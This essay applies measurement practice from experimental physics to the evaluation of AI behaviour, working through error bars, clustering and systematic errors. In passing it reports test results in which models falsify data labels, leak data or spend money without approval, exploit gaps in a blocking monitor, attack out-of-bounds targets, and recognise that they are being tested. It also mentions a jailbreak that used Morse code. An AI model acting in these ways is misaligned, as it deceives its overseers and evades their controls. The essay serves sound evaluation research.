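# Measurement practices from experimental physics and the evaluation of AI behaviour

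## What physicists and AI evaluators mean by a measurement

Metrology is the science of measurement and its application. It covers the units used to express quantities, the instruments used to measure them, and the rules for stating how far a result can be trusted. Its international organisation began in 1875, when seventeen nations signed the Metre Convention in Paris. Experimental physicists also guard against their own mistakes. They list every source of error they can identify, calibrate instruments against known standards, hide results from themselves during analysis, and repeat measurements on independent equipment.

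The evaluation of artificial intelligence (AI) is a much newer practice. Developers, government institutes and academic researchers test models and publish the results as numbers, such as the percentage of exam questions a model answers correctly or of test situations in which it lies to a user. Companies and regulators rely on these tests when deciding whether a model is safe to release. Physicists and evaluators both speak of measuring, but physicists attach obligations to the word that evaluators have only recently begun to discuss.

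### The physicists' terms

The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), a body of eight international organisations, maintains the standard vocabulary of measurement. The third edition (JCGM, 2012) defines measurement as the process of experimentally obtaining one or more values that can reasonably be attributed to a quantity. Measurement requires a description of the quantity that suits the intended use of the result, a procedure, and a calibrated measuring system.

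The *measurand* is the quantity that a measurement is meant to determine, and specifying it usually means stating the conditions as well as naming the quantity. Steel expands as it warms, for example, so the length of a steel rod has to be specified at a particular temperature, such as 20 °C. If the workshop is at 23 °C, the rod will be slightly longer, and the metrologist has to correct for the difference. Sometimes the instrument itself changes the quantity being measured. A voltmeter that draws appreciable current can lower the voltage of the battery under test, so that the reading no longer matches the voltage of the battery on its own.

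*Error* is the difference between a measured value and the true value. If a stone has a mass of exactly 250.0 g and a laboratory balance shows 250.9 g, the error is 0.9 g, but the person at the balance cannot know this because they don't know the true mass. Technical Note 1297 from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 1994) explains that error is in general unknown, while uncertainty can be evaluated. *Uncertainty* describes the spread of values that the mass could reasonably have, given the information available. A poor balance may by luck show a value within a milligram of the true mass, in which case the error is negligible but the uncertainty is still large.

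Measurement error has two components. If the person weighs the stone sixteen times, draughts and vibration will make the readings scatter, with a standard deviation of, say, 0.8 g. This is *random error*, and averaging reduces it. The mean of sixteen readings has a standard deviation of 0.8/√16 = 0.2 g, and with 1,600 readings this falls to 0.02 g. Suppose that dirt on the pan also adds 0.7 g to every reading. This is *systematic error*, and averaging does not reduce it. With more readings, the mean converges on 250.7 g, which is 0.7 g too high. The single reading of 250.9 g contained 0.7 g of systematic error and 0.2 g of random error.

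NIST warns that whether an error counts as random or systematic can depend on how a quantity enters the measurement. For example, if a technician makes a small random error when zeroing a balance and doesn't zero it again that month, every weighing for the rest of the month will have the same systematic error.

Metrologists state uncertainty as one standard deviation, called the *standard uncertainty*. They may estimate part of it from the scatter of repeated readings (a Type A evaluation) and part from other information, such as the certificate that came with the balance (Type B). Multiplying the standard uncertainty by a coverage factor *k* gives an *expanded uncertainty*. If the standard uncertainty is 0.5 g, the result with *k* = 2 is 250.7 ± 1.0 g. NIST uses *k* = 2 by convention, because it gives an interval of roughly 95% when the normal distribution applies and the standard uncertainty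 is well known; *k* = 3 gives more than 99%. NIST regards a result as complete only when it includes a quantitative statement of its uncertainty, and requires its scientists to list all the components of that uncertainty.

Metrologists still disagree about these terms. The minutes of JCGM's *28th Meeting* (2026) record a proposal to redefine measurement uncertainty, in non-mathematical terms, as "doubt about the value of the measurand that remains after making a measurement". Of the roughly 450 people who gave an opinion at a webinar in July 2025, two thirds were in favour, but half wanted more justification. The committee's vocabulary group kept the older definition in the draft fourth edition.

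### The parts of a behavioural evaluation

Some tests of AI models measure what a model can do, and others measure what it tends to do when nothing compels it. The *Singapore Consensus* (2025), a conference statement of research priorities by Song, Xue, Ong and colleagues, calls these capabilities and propensities. A model may be able to write convincing lies but rarely do so. Its capabilities affect how much harm is possible, and its propensities affect how likely that harm is.

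A *behavioural evaluation* covers both what a model is able to do and how it tends to act, and these are different measurands. Someone who tests for a dangerous ability looks for the best performance that any method can draw out of the model, so a low score may only mean that the tester did not try hard enough. The *Singapore Consensus* mentions a system that consistently gave bomb-building instructions when users asked in Morse code, which nobody discovered until after its release. A tendency is a frequency, which only has meaning over a stated range of situations. The question "How often does the model deceive?" is incomplete until someone specifies the circumstances, as is "How long is the rod?" The comparison to physics is most difficult for tendencies.

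In an invented evaluation of deception, the evaluators write 100 scenario templates. In one, the model is a shop's assistant that has mishandled an order, and the customer writes to ask what went wrong. Each template has five variants that differ in wording and incidental details, so there are 500 scenarios, and the model responds once to each. A second large language model (LLM), the *LLM judge*, checks every response against a written definition of deception. It flags 60 of the 500, and the evaluators report a deception rate of 12.0%.

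Between the idea of deception and that figure lies a chain of components, most of which have a rough counterpart in a physics laboratory.

| Link in the chain | In the invented evaluation | Nearest physical counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios | 100 templates | Samples from a larger stock of material |
| Prompt wording | Five variants of each template | How the operator prepares and positions each sample |
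| Harness | System prompt, tools, agent loop and resource limits | The mounting, power supply and surroundings |
| Model and its sampling | One response to each scenario | The object under test, with an output that fluctuates |
| LLM judge | A yes-or-no flag for each response | The detector, with its misses and false alarms |
| Aggregated rate | 60/500 = 12.0% | The calculation that turns readings into a result |

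A language model builds its text piece by piece, usually sampling each piece at random from a set of probabilities, so the same prompt can produce an honest answer on one run and a deceptive one on the next. Physicists have long dealt with this kind of randomness. The number of clicks from a radioactive source varies from minute to minute even when the underlying rate is steady, and physicists measure that rate.

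The harness, the software around the model in a test, fits the table less neatly because it can count as part of either the surroundings or the object. Truong and Koyejo (2025), in *AI Measurement Science*, point out that every AI evaluation produces a table with the tested systems as rows and the test items as columns. The main design decision, they write, is what counts as a row. For knowledge tests, a row is typically a single model. For tests of agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, it is a model together with its harness, because the harness's search strategy, tools and error recovery contribute substantially to the score. They cite the software engineering benchmark SWE-bench, with 134 such combinations and 500 tasks. Most headlines name only the model, although the score partly reflects the harness. The 12.0% in the invented evaluation is likewise a score for the model in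 that particular harness.

The judge's verdict raises a different difficulty. "Deceptive" and "not deceptive" are categories, like the colour of a paint sample, and JCGM holds that measurement does not apply to such *nominal properties*. Counting does qualify as measurement, so the 12.0% is a quantity, a ratio of two counts, but each of the 500 verdicts behind it is a classification. Metrology's vocabulary is changing in response to medical laboratories, which classify samples all the time. ISO/IEC's draft fourth edition of the *International vocabulary of metrology (VIM)* (2026), which went to a vote between April and July 2026, has a new chapter on the "examination" of nominal properties, with entries for examination uncertainty and examination calibration. If the chapter stands, metrologists will have standard terms for asking how reliable a deception flag is.

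The 12.0% can be read as a measurement of three different quantities. The most modest is the rate at which this judge flags this model on these scenarios. NIST accepts measurands that depend on a particular method for their definition, provided that the report names the method and the name of the quantity shows the dependence. On this reading the judge cannot be mistaken, because whatever it flags counts. A more demanding measurand is the share of responses that meet the written definition of deception. A judge that mistakes role-play for lying then introduces a systematic error, which running 5,000 scenarios instead of 500 would not reduce. The most demanding of the three is the rate at which the model deceives people in ordinary use. The choice of scenarios, the harness and the model's possible recognition of the test then become sources of error too, and the evaluator also has to consider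 construct validity, which is whether the test measures the property it is named after.

A published figure of 12.0% could have any of these meanings, and readers will probably assume the most demanding one. For the invented evaluation, let the measurand be the share of responses that meet the written definition, over scenarios of the kind the templates represent, in the stated harness and with the stated sampling settings. Even then, people will disagree about whether a technically true but misleading answer counts as deception, and a definition of finite length cannot settle every such case. JCGM calls the resulting spread *definitional uncertainty* and treats it as the practical minimum uncertainty for any measurement of that measurand. It is usually tiny for the length of a steel rod, but may well not be for deception.

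### Calls for a measurement science of AI

*Metrology for AI* (Welty, Paritosh and Aroyo, 2019) made the case for borrowing from metrology before chatbots were common. It started from the observation that a benchmark, a fixed set of test items with reference answers, is an instrument. Scientists who report a length also report the instrument's precision and the smallest change it can detect, but AI researchers routinely announced that one system had beaten another without asking whether their benchmark could detect so small a difference.

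Welty and colleagues used the example of WS353, a set of 353 word pairs whose similarity people had rated from 0 to 10. A system's score was the rank correlation between its ratings and the average human ratings. Four systems scored between 0.739 and 0.841, which seemed to show steady progress. But the human raters disagreed, with an average standard deviation of 1.7 points. When Welty and colleagues compared each system with each of thirteen raters, the systems' average correlations ranged only from 0.498 to 0.562, and each system's correlation varied between raters with a standard deviation above 0.1. None of the six pairwise comparisons between systems came near statistical significance (the p-values lay between 0.19 and 0.72), and they concluded that the benchmark could not distinguish the four systems.

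That conclusion is somewhat too strong. Their significance test appears to treat the thirteen correlations for each system as an independent sample, although the same thirteen people were used for every system. A paired comparison would have been more sensitive. In a further analysis, which used the distances between word pairs instead of their ranks, they did find significant differences, but a different system came first. The case does show that the winner depended on the choice of analysis, and readers could not have known this from the published scores.

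Later calls have been broader. *Benchmarks as Microscopes* (2024) argues that model metrology should be its own discipline, partly because work on rigour had been reactive, with researchers exposing cheating and faults in existing benchmarks but not establishing good practice in advance. The *Singapore Consensus* finds that current approaches to AI risk assessment generally lack standardisation, repeatability and precision. It adds that better metrology would reduce the need for large safety margins and make it possible to tell more precisely when a system has crossed a risk threshold. If a developer had promised to hold back any model that deceives in more than 15% of cases, it would be hard to tell whether a result of 12.0% was reliably below that limit without knowing its uncertainty.

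The most detailed agenda comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of NIST. Keller, Steed and Bergman, in *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, write that many evaluations do not state precisely what they measured, let alone whether the measurement is valid, and they set out open questions under three headings:

- **Validity.** How can evaluators establish construct validity? Do results carry over to other domains, and from tests before release to real use? How much do scores depend on the choice of prompt, or on overlap between test items and training data? When is an LLM judge reliable?
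- **Interpretation.** How should evaluators identify, quantify and communicate the sources of uncertainty? Which human or other non-AI baselines does a score need? How can one compare models, or resolve a conflict between benchmarks? What should a report contain?
- **Measurement in the field.** How can researchers measure the effects of AI systems, and of safeguards, on real outcomes after release? How should users, subject experts and the public take part?

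Physicists have worked out answers to several of these questions, at least for their own instruments. They use an uncertainty budget to identify sources of uncertainty, and checking a judge resembles calibrating a detector. The list does not include hiding the result during analysis, though Keller and colleagues offer the list only as an initial selection.

Metrologists have also taken up the subject. In November 2025, JCGM's working group on uncertainty held a workshop on AI, where experts from national metrology institutes gave presentations. The group concluded that the two communities need a shared terminology and that uncertainty matters in AI classification tasks. Neither the evaluators nor the metrologists have yet settled which of the physicists' practices would work in a test of behaviour, and whether each would shift a figure like the 12.0%, widen the range around it, or change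 what it measures.

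## How evaluation scores and their random error are reported now

Developers publish most of their behavioural results in *system cards*, documents that accompany new models and describe how the developer tested them. In the cards of late 2026, some results come with a 95% confidence interval, which plays a similar role to a metrologist's expanded uncertainty. Many results have no interval, and the way uncertainty is reported can differ between tables in the same card.

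### What developers and benchmarks publish

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a 95% interval for every refusal rate in its table on jailbreaks, which are adversarial prompts meant to make a model give harmful help. A later table covers simulated office work, in which ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions give the model chances to leak data or spend money without approval. The rate of misaligned outcomes was 3.4% for GPT-6 Astra and 18.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. That table has no intervals, and OpenAI does not state how many tasks it used.

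For some other results, OpenAI gives raw counts, so readers can calculate an interval themselves. The company had both models redo the last turn of 54,218 past coding tasks, and an automated monitor flagged seriously misaligned actions 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. OpenAI reports this as a 53% reduction. If the two counts are independent, the 95% interval for the reduction is about 30% to 69%, so Astra very probably did better, but the size of the improvement is uncertain. OpenAI mentions synthetic tests of the monitor but does not say how often human reviewers agree with its flags.

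The same card includes results from Apollo Research, an outside evaluator. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs and Sol in 36 of 100. The 95% intervals are roughly 0.11% to 0.27% for Astra and 27% to 46% for Sol, so chance cannot explain the gap. But all of these runs repeated one task, so even 10,000 of them give little information about how often Astra would falsify data in a different one.

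Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a slight drop in factual accuracy as "within error bars", and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes slightly lower results on election integrity as "within the margin of error". These phrases are hard to interpret without knowing how wide the error bars are, because a wide margin can hide a real decline. The model card for Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* gives a table of benchmark scores as of August 2026 and refers readers to a separate page for the methods.

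Public benchmarks also report error inconsistently. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) reports that SWE-bench and the agent benchmark Tau-bench give scores with no interval, while AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena give intervals that account for the choice of items. MLE-bench and PaperBench account only for variation between repeated runs of the same items. OpenAI used this last approach in its August 2025 GPT-5 system card, and warned that it "can lead to overly tight confidence intervals".

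Messing reanalysed one such case, Terminal-Bench 2.0, which ranks models on 89 command-line tasks. The published intervals reflect variation between reruns of those tasks, and they do not overlap for four of the sixteen pairs of models with adjacent ranks. Messing's intervals also account for the choice of tasks and harness, and they overlap for all sixteen pairs.

### The standard error of a rate

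The statistics that evaluators need are decades old. Evan Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) explains how to apply them to language models, and later work usually starts from it. In *evalci*, a software library that does these calculations, Chandrahas (2026) says the dominant practice is still to report one accuracy figure per model and declare the model with the higher figure better.

The simplest calculation treats each response as a draw from a larger population of possible responses. Every response counts as 1 if the judge flags it and 0 if not. If the underlying rate is *p*, a single response has a standard deviation of √(*p*(1 − *p*)), and the average of *n* independent responses has a standard error of

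√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

In the invented deception evaluation, the judge flagged 60 of 500 responses, or 12%, so the standard error is √(0.12 × 0.88/500) = 0.0145, or 1.45 percentage points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of 12%, from 9.2% to 14.8%. Metrologists usually round the 1.96 to 2. If a developer had promised a limit of 15%, the top of the interval would be just below it.

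Because *n* is under a square root, halving the standard error takes four times as many scenarios. An interval of plus or minus one point would need more than 4,000.

### Rerunning old items and drawing new ones

A standard error describes how much a result would vary if someone repeated the evaluation, either with the same scenarios or with a new set. If a model has a 12% chance of deceiving in each of 500 scenarios, the number of deceptive responses will vary around 60 when evaluators rerun those scenarios, and the rate will have a standard deviation of 1.45 percentage points. A second model might always deceive in 60 of the scenarios and never in the other 440. Every rerun would then give exactly 60, so an interval calculated from reruns would have zero width. But a new set of 500 scenarios could contain more or fewer in which the second model deceives, so its rate would vary between sets,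 again with a standard deviation of 1.45 points.

Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) name the two measurands separately in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3). *Benchmark accuracy* is performance on the test's fixed set of items, and *generalized accuracy* is performance on all potential items similar to those. The simple formula works for both imagined models if the measurand is generalized accuracy, but if it is benchmark accuracy, the formula gives an error bar that is right for the first model and far too wide for the second.

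NIST found the same pattern in real data from 22 models on three benchmarks. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of AI 800-3, shows the results for GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions. The simple formula gave valid intervals for generalized accuracy, but its intervals for benchmark accuracy were much wider than necessary. Some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. For these pairs, one model was reliably better on the benchmark's own questions, but the results didn't establish whether it would be better on a new set.

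Either interval can be correct if it matches the measurand. Someone who wants to know whether an update changed a model's behaviour on a fixed set of tests needs only the uncertainty from reruns. The measurand in the invented evaluation covers all scenarios of the kind the templates represent, so the interval must also include the uncertainty from the choice of scenarios. An interval from reruns alone would be too narrow.

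NIST also tried a more elaborate method, the *generalised linear mixed model*. In a simple version, the chance *p* that a model answers item *i* correctly follows

log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *a* + *u*ᵢ,

where *a* is the model's overall ability and *u*ᵢ is the easiness of the item. The method assumes that the values of *u*ᵢ come from a bell curve and estimates the width of that curve from the data. In NIST's tests the estimated accuracies were similar to plain averages, but the intervals for generalized accuracy were narrower. The extra precision depends on extra assumptions, which the method lets evaluators check to some degree.

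The mixed model also separates variation between items from inconsistency on the same item. The models that NIST tested averaged about 83% on two sets of reasoning problems. In one set, word problems about simple tables, the models were fairly consistent on each question, but some questions were much harder than others. In the other set, which asked whether an argument was logically valid, the questions differed less in difficulty and the models were less consistent on each. An evaluator of deception could use the same breakdown to decide how many times to run each scenario, since running each one ten times largely wastes money if a model's behaviour varies mostly between scenarios.

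NIST's estimates of difficulty were only weakly related to the difficulty labels that GPQA-Diamond's question writers had assigned. People and models may find different questions hard, or the labels may be a poor guide to difficulty even for people.

### Scenarios that share a template

The simple formula assumes that the 500 responses are independent, but they probably aren't, because they come from 100 templates with five variants each. If the model lies to the customer about a mishandled order in one variant, it is more likely to lie in the other four, which are the same story in different words. Statisticians call this *clustering*.

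The *intraclass correlation*, ρ, measures how alike the responses within a template are. It is 0 if responses to two variants of one template are no more alike than responses to two unrelated scenarios, and 1 if all five variants always receive the same verdict. With ρ = 0.25, the chance of a deceptive response to one variant is 34% if the response to another variant of that template was deceptive, compared with 12% overall.

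For clusters of equal size *m*, the variance of the average is multiplied by the *design effect*, 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ. With five variants and a correlation ρ of 0.25, this is 1 + 4 × 0.25 = 2. The standard error grows by a factor of √2, from 1.45 to 2.06 points, and the 500 responses give the same precision as 250 independent ones.

| Correlation within templates | Design effect | Standard error | 95% interval |
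|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.45 points | 9.2% to 14.8% |
| 0.25 | 2 | 2.06 points | 8.0% to 16.0% |
| 1 | 5 | 3.25 points | 5.6% to 18.4% |

With a correlation of 0.25, the rate is still 12.0%, but the interval includes the developer's 15% limit. A reader who saw only the rate would not know this.

Evaluators can avoid guessing the correlation by calculating a separate deception rate for each of the 100 templates, taking the standard deviation of those rates and dividing it by √100. If the standard deviation is 20.6 points, the standard error is 2.06 points, which already accounts for the clustering. In metrology this is a Type A evaluation, with the template as the unit of repetition.

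Writing more variants of the same templates helps little. At a correlation of 0.25, an unlimited number of variants would still leave a standard error of 1.6 points, because there would be only 100 templates. Five hundred templates with one variant each would give a standard error of 1.45 points, though they would take longer to write.

Sampling several responses to the same prompt also produces clusters. Chandrahas cites Miller's finding that standard errors that account for clustering can be more than three times as large as the simple ones. An increase that large means a design effect above nine, so the evaluation would contain less than a ninth of the information its item count suggests.

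### Comparing two models

Suppose the developer retrains the model and runs it on the same 500 scenarios, and the judge now flags 45 responses, or 9.0%. One way to assess the drop of 3.0 points, ignoring clustering, is to treat the two results as separate samples and add their variances. This gives a standard error of 1.94 points for the difference and a 95% interval from −0.8 to 6.8 points. The interval includes zero, so the developer could not rule out that retraining had no effect.

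That analysis ignores that both models responded to the same scenarios. If the judge flagged both models in 35 scenarios, only the old model in 25 and only the new one in 10, the verdicts differ in 35 scenarios and agree in 465. The 465 contribute nothing to the difference between the models. A *paired comparison* uses the 35 where the verdicts differ, and its standard error is about √(25 + 10)/500, or 1.18 points. The interval narrows to 0.7 to 5.3 points, which excludes zero, because scenarios that are hard for both models no longer add noise.

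A paired comparison requires results for individual items, but developers often publish only totals. Chandrahas had only totals when reanalysing a published table of nine models' scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge with 14,042 questions. Chandrahas therefore treated the scores as separate samples and corrected for all 36 possible comparisons between the models. Three of the eight gaps between models with neighbouring scores were not statistically significant.

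The smallest of the three gaps, 0.8 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, has a standard error of about 0.37 points, so it would pass the usual significance test without the correction. A paired comparison might also have separated the models, so Chandrahas treats three as an upper bound. Even so, if differences of about one point are marginal with 14,042 questions, they are very weak evidence in an evaluation with 500.

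Evaluators can work out in advance how many items a comparison needs. *Power* is the chance that a test will detect a difference that really exists. To have 80% power at the usual 5% significance level, with separate samples, each model needs about

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)]/(*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

scenarios. Detecting a fall from 12% to 9% takes about 1,640 per model. With 500, the evaluators would miss a real improvement of that size about two times in three. A paired design needs fewer scenarios and a clustered one needs more.

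The formula can be used to check published claims. When OpenAI showed Astra a policy on when to ask users for confirmation, the rate of misaligned outcomes in the office tasks fell from 3.4% to 3.0%, and OpenAI writes that the policy reduced the rate further. Detecting so small a change reliably would take two separate samples of about 30,000 tasks each. Pairing would lower that number, but without knowing the number of tasks, readers cannot tell whether the policy helped Astra. For the older GPT-5.6 Sol, the rate fell from 18.8% to 8.0%, and a few hundred tasks would be enough to confirm that.

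The number of transcripts matters in the same way for Anthropic's test of evaluation awareness in Claude Mythos 5.2. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that a judge scored audit transcripts from 1 to 10 for signs that the model had recognised a test and acted on that recognition. The score was 6 or higher in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. With 100 transcripts per model, the standard error of this gap would be 6.9 percentage points, and the gap could easily be due to chance. With 1,000 per model, the standard error would be 2.2 points, and the gap would probably not be due to chance.

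### Very small and very large tests

All of these formulas assume that results vary from sample to sample along a bell curve. This approximation works well when a test produces many of both outcomes, but poorly when one outcome is rare. If a model deceives in none of 20 scenarios, the formula gives a standard error of zero and an interval from 0% to 0%, which wrongly implies certainty that the model never deceives. A model that deceives 10% of the time would still have about a 12% chance of not deceiving in any of the 20 scenarios.

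Safety evaluators have this problem even in fairly large tests, because the behaviour they look for is often rare. The UK's AI Security Institute gave Astra simulated hacking challenges in which the internet was out of bounds, and the model attacked outside targets in 2 of 500 samples. The standard formula gives an interval from −0.2% to 1.0%, although a rate can't be negative. The *Wilson interval*, which Chandrahas includes in the library for yes-or-no results, runs from 0.1% to 1.4%. The upper end matters most for safety, and the standard formula understates it by about a third.

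For the invented evaluation, the two methods nearly agree. The Wilson interval for 60 out of 500 is 9.4% to 15.1%, compared with 9.2% to 14.8% for the other method, but only the Wilson interval extends past the developer's 15% limit. A release decision should not depend on which of two accepted formulas an analyst happened to use, so a developer with such a limit would do well to specify the formula in advance.

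Results of zero need particular care because they can occur by chance even when the true rate is above zero. In one of OpenAI's tests, a second model blocked one of the tested model's actions and told it not to attempt anything similar. GPT-5.6 Sol exploited gaps in the blocking system in 0.3% of runs, and Astra never did. If Astra's true rate were also 0.3%, the chance of seeing no such behaviour would be more than half in 200 runs, but only about 5% in 1,000 runs. OpenAI's text does not give the number of runs. OpenAI cautions that observing no failures in these tests does not show that the model will respect every restriction elsewhere.

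In large tests the interval can become too narrow. Messing used LLM judges to score matches from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare the answers of two models. The target was the average verdict over three judges and five wordings of the grading prompt. A 95% interval calculated from one judge and one wording contained the target about as often as it should with 100 matches, but only 78% of the time with 2,000. The extra data had narrowed the interval around the verdict of one judge with one wording, which differed from the average. Messing proposes estimating how much of the variation comes from judges and prompts and including it in the uncertainty.

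### What official guides ask evaluators to report

Official guidance on this is new. In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on a draft guide, AI 800-2, and acknowledged that consistent practices were only beginning to emerge. The voluntary guide covers how to choose objectives and benchmarks, run the tests, and analyse and report the results.

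A more specific document followed in July 2026, when ten governments and the institutes that test AI for them issued the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* on automated evaluation. It builds on the NIST draft and addresses outside evaluators who use existing tests. The guide asks them to:

- report results with a standard error, a confidence interval or a similar statement of uncertainty;
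- use power analysis, where possible, to decide how many items they need;
- run each item several times, and document how many;
- check an LLM judge against human graders on a representative sample;
- record the model version, the provider and all relevant settings, and keep the full logs.

These requests would fill many of the gaps in current system cards. But the request for uncertainty is a single sentence that does not specify what the interval should cover. An evaluator who reran 89 fixed tasks and reported the spread could claim to have complied, although NIST had already explained why that interval may be too narrow. Some of the guide's recommendations also conflict. It suggests using most of a test's items to tune prompts and settings and keeping 20–30% for the final score. In a test of 500 items, that would leave 100 to 150 and roughly double the standard error.

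The guide also excludes propensity evaluations, such as the invented test of deception, even though most of the statistics are the same. It deals mainly with tests of ability, and the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science may cover other kinds in future publications.

An evaluator could choose to follow the guide's advice. They would then report that the judge flagged 60 of 500 responses, a deception rate of 12.0% with a standard error of 2.06 percentage points, clustered by template. They would also state that the responses came from 100 templates, with five variants each and one response per variant. Readers could see that the 15% limit is within the confidence interval. They would still need the comparison with human graders, because the interval does not cover systematic errors by the judge.

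## Finding and correcting systematic errors

The standard error of 2.06 points in the invented deception evaluation does not account for systematic errors. Physicists find these errors by deliberately changing the experiment or by measuring something whose true value they already know.

The simplest way to find a systematic error is a *null test*, a measurement whose correct result is known to be zero. An empty balance should show 0.0 g, but the one with dirt on its pan shows 0.7 g. Null tests miss some errors, since a balance that reads 1% too high still shows zero when it is empty. The technician can also change one condition at a time, such as by closing a window or moving the balance to another bench, and see whether the stone's measured mass changes. If two conditions changed together, the technician would not know which was responsible. If the reading depends on temperature, the technician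 can measure the temperature with a thermometer beside the balance. The technician then corrects the result if the size of the effect is known, or states how large the effect could be if only its limits are known.

### Trains and the mass of the Z boson

The Large Electron–Positron collider (LEP) was a 27-kilometre ring at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. Physicists used it to measure the mass of the Z boson, one of the particles that carry the weak nuclear force. They varied the energy of the beams, counted the Z bosons produced at each energy, and worked out the mass from the position of the peak. Any error in the beam energy therefore became an error in the mass. LEP's four detectors all used the same beams, so agreement among them would not have ruled out such an error.

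The physicists could measure the beam energy to within about 0.2 MeV (million electronvolts). The spins of the circulating particles tend to line up, and a radio-frequency field destroys the alignment if it has exactly the right frequency, which depends on the energy. The physicists could use this method only occasionally, so in between they predicted the energy from the magnetic field and the path of the beam. *Experimental Tests of the Standard Model* reports that the predictions scattered around the direct measurements by about 5 MeV, and that physicists eventually found a correlation with the running of TGV trains.

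*Precise Determination of the Z Resonance Parameters at LEP* explains that current leaking from an electric railway flowed through the LEP tunnel and disturbed the magnets that bent the beam. This made the beam energy rise steadily over the hours that a beam circulated. The Moon also affected the energy, because tides in the Earth's crust slightly deformed the ring. Physicists tracked the effects of heavy rain and the water level of Lake Geneva as well.

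The physicists corrected for the trains and tides by including both in their energy model. *Combination procedure for the precise determination of Z boson parameters* notes that the model gave each experiment a beam energy for every 15 minutes of data. The physicists also planned the runs so that slow drifts would tend to cancel. In 1993 and 1995 they tried to alternate between energies above and below the peak in successive runs of about ten hours, according to *Polarization and Centre-of-mass Energy Calibration at FCC-ee* (2019). If they had taken all the low-energy data in spring and all the high-energy data in autumn, a seasonal drift could have moved one side of the peak. The final uncertainty on the Z boson's mass was 2.1 MeV, or about 23 parts per million.

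### The loose cable at OPERA

In September 2011, physicists working on OPERA, a neutrino detector under the Gran Sasso massif in Italy, reported that neutrinos had travelled the 730 km from CERN in about 60 nanoseconds less than light would have taken. They had measured about 15,000 neutrinos, which reduced the random uncertainty to about 7 nanoseconds, so chance could not explain the result.

The revised version of their paper, *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector* (Adam, Agafonova and colleagues, 2011), describes many checks. Neutrino arrival times differed by 16.4 ± 15.8 ns between day and night, and by 15.6 ± 15.0 ns between summer and the spring and autumn months. Neither difference is a clear effect. The physicists also found electronic noise in the proton signal they used for timing. The same noise appeared when the accelerator sent no protons to the neutrino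 target, so they knew it did not come from the beam and filtered it out.

The error that mattered was in an 8.3 km optical fibre that carried a time signal from a GPS receiver to the underground detector. The physicists had measured its delay in 2006 and 2007, and when they measured it again in December 2011, it was 73 ns longer. Somebody had not connected an optical cable properly, so less light reached the receiving circuit, which responded late. After the cable was reconnected, the delay returned to within 2 ns of its 2006 value.

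*Determination of a time-shift in the OPERA set-up* (Agafonova, Antonioli and colleagues, 2012) established when the fault began. The analysis used 306 muons, particles produced by cosmic rays, that had passed horizontally through OPERA and through LVD, another detector about 160 m away. The time difference between the two detectors was shifted by 73 ± 9 ns throughout the period from August 2008 to December 2011, which covered all the neutrino data. Comparisons of day with night and of summer with other seasons had not revealed the fault because they can detect only errors that differ between the groups compared.

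The detector had another fault besides the loose cable. Its main clock ran at slightly the wrong frequency, which made some events appear up to 74 ns too late. Correcting only for the cable would have changed the neutrinos' measured arrival from 60 ns early to about 13 ns late. With both corrections, Adam and colleagues found that the neutrinos arrived 6.5 ns early, with a random uncertainty of 7.4 ns and a systematic uncertainty of about 8 ns, which is consistent with the speed of light. The physicists would have missed the clock error if they had stopped looking once they found a fault of roughly the right size.

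### What to do when a check passes or fails

The day and night results differed by 16.4 ns. In *Systematic Errors*, the particle physicist Roger Barlow argues against adding such differences to the uncertainty out of caution. He describes a common recipe in which physicists alter their analysis in arbitrary ways, add up all the resulting changes, and defend the total as "conservative". Physicists who follow this recipe confuse evaluating an uncertainty with checking for a mistake.

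Barlow's example of an uncertainty is a steel ruler that was accurate at 15 °C but is now in a warmer laboratory. If the physicist knows the new temperature, they can correct for the expansion. If they know it only to within a few degrees, they can vary the assumed temperature by that amount, and the change in the result is a real uncertainty. Comparing data taken on Tuesdays with the rest is a check, because the day of the week should make no difference. *Practical Statistics for Particle Physics* (2019) distinguishes the two by whether the physicist expects an effect and whether they know how much to vary the condition. If both are true, the exercise evaluates an uncertainty.

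When a check passes, Barlow's rule is to do nothing. The physicist looked for an effect and decided there wasn't one, so allowing for one would be inconsistent. Adding the small differences to the uncertainty would also penalise careful people, because their stated uncertainty would grow with every extra check. Barlow warns too that the larger uncertainty could hide a bad result.

When a check fails, the physicist should look for a mistake first in the check itself, and then in the analysis. Sometimes the failure reveals a real effect. For example, a ruler may give different results after lunch because the room is warmer then. Adding the discrepancy to the uncertainty is a last resort, because the discrepancy may be larger or smaller under other conditions.

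Deciding whether a check has passed takes some care, since a part of the data always resembles the whole. For a simple average, Barlow gives the standard error of the difference between a subset and the full set as

√(*σ*²(subset) − *σ*²(full set)).

Suppose the evaluators look at 50 of the 100 templates in the deception evaluation and find a rate of 14.0%, compared with 12.0% overall. The standard errors are 2.91 and 2.06 points, so the difference has a standard error of √(2.91² − 2.06²), or 2.06 points. The difference of 2.0 points is less than one standard error, so the evaluators should leave their uncertainty unchanged. They should also take into account how many checks they have made, since about one in twenty will show a difference of about two standard errors or more by chance.

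### Resource limits, servers and elicitation

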